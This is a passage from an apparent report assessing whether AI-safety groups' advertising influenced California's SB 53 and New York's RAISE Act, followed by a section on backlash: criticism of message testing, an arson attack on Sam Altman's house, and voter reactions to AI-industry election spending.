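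Newsom had also commissioned an expert report. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to that report and to the lack of federal legislation. It includes a joint statement of support from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, the academics who led the report. The announcement does not mention public pressure. Governors rarely admit to giving in to pressure, so the omission would mean little if Newsom's other reasons for signing were weak. But a milder bill, neutral companies and his own experts' advice are enough to explain why he signed.

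The earlier campaign, which included a banner flown over the Capitol, may have helped indirectly. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and perhaps no expert group or SB 53. But that credits the work of writing SB 1047 and getting it through the legislature. The ads would deserve credit only if Newsom would have dropped the subject without them.

In New York, the known ads about the RAISE Act came from its opponents, and Hochul signed a much weaker version. The AI Alliance's campaign doesn't deserve much credit for that either, because it was small and Hochul had a ready-made alternative in SB 53, which California had already enacted and much of the industry had accepted.

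None of these accounts of the two California bills credits an ad with changing a decision. Better evidence would have to come from the governors' staff, who could say whether anyone discussed the plane or whether calls to the office increased after an ad. But staff may forget what influenced them or prefer to say that they followed the evidence.

### Backlash

The groups' message testing has drawn criticism. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, though it strongly disagrees with them. This criticism is a problem for groups like FLI that want to stop superintelligence but advertise about jobs and children. If viewers think a group chose its subject because it tested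 well, they may trust the group less, even when what it says about jobs is true.

Violence is a more serious worry. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggested that violence may have been foreseeable once a small technical community had raised the alarm without first building a broad movement to give frightened people something useful to do. There is no evidence that the suspect had seen a paid ad. But any group that tells millions of people they may soon die should expect a few of them to react in extreme ways, and needs to offer them a peaceful way to act.

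The AI industry's election spending may have caused more backlash against the industry than any of the safety groups' ads did. In the survey of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about 85% of voters were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterms. Roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. But Guardrails Action, which co-sponsored the poll, campaigns against such money, and voters often ignore donors when they choose a candidate. If the finding is right, the backlash could also hurt candidates whom Public First supports, because Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees donated to its super PAC.
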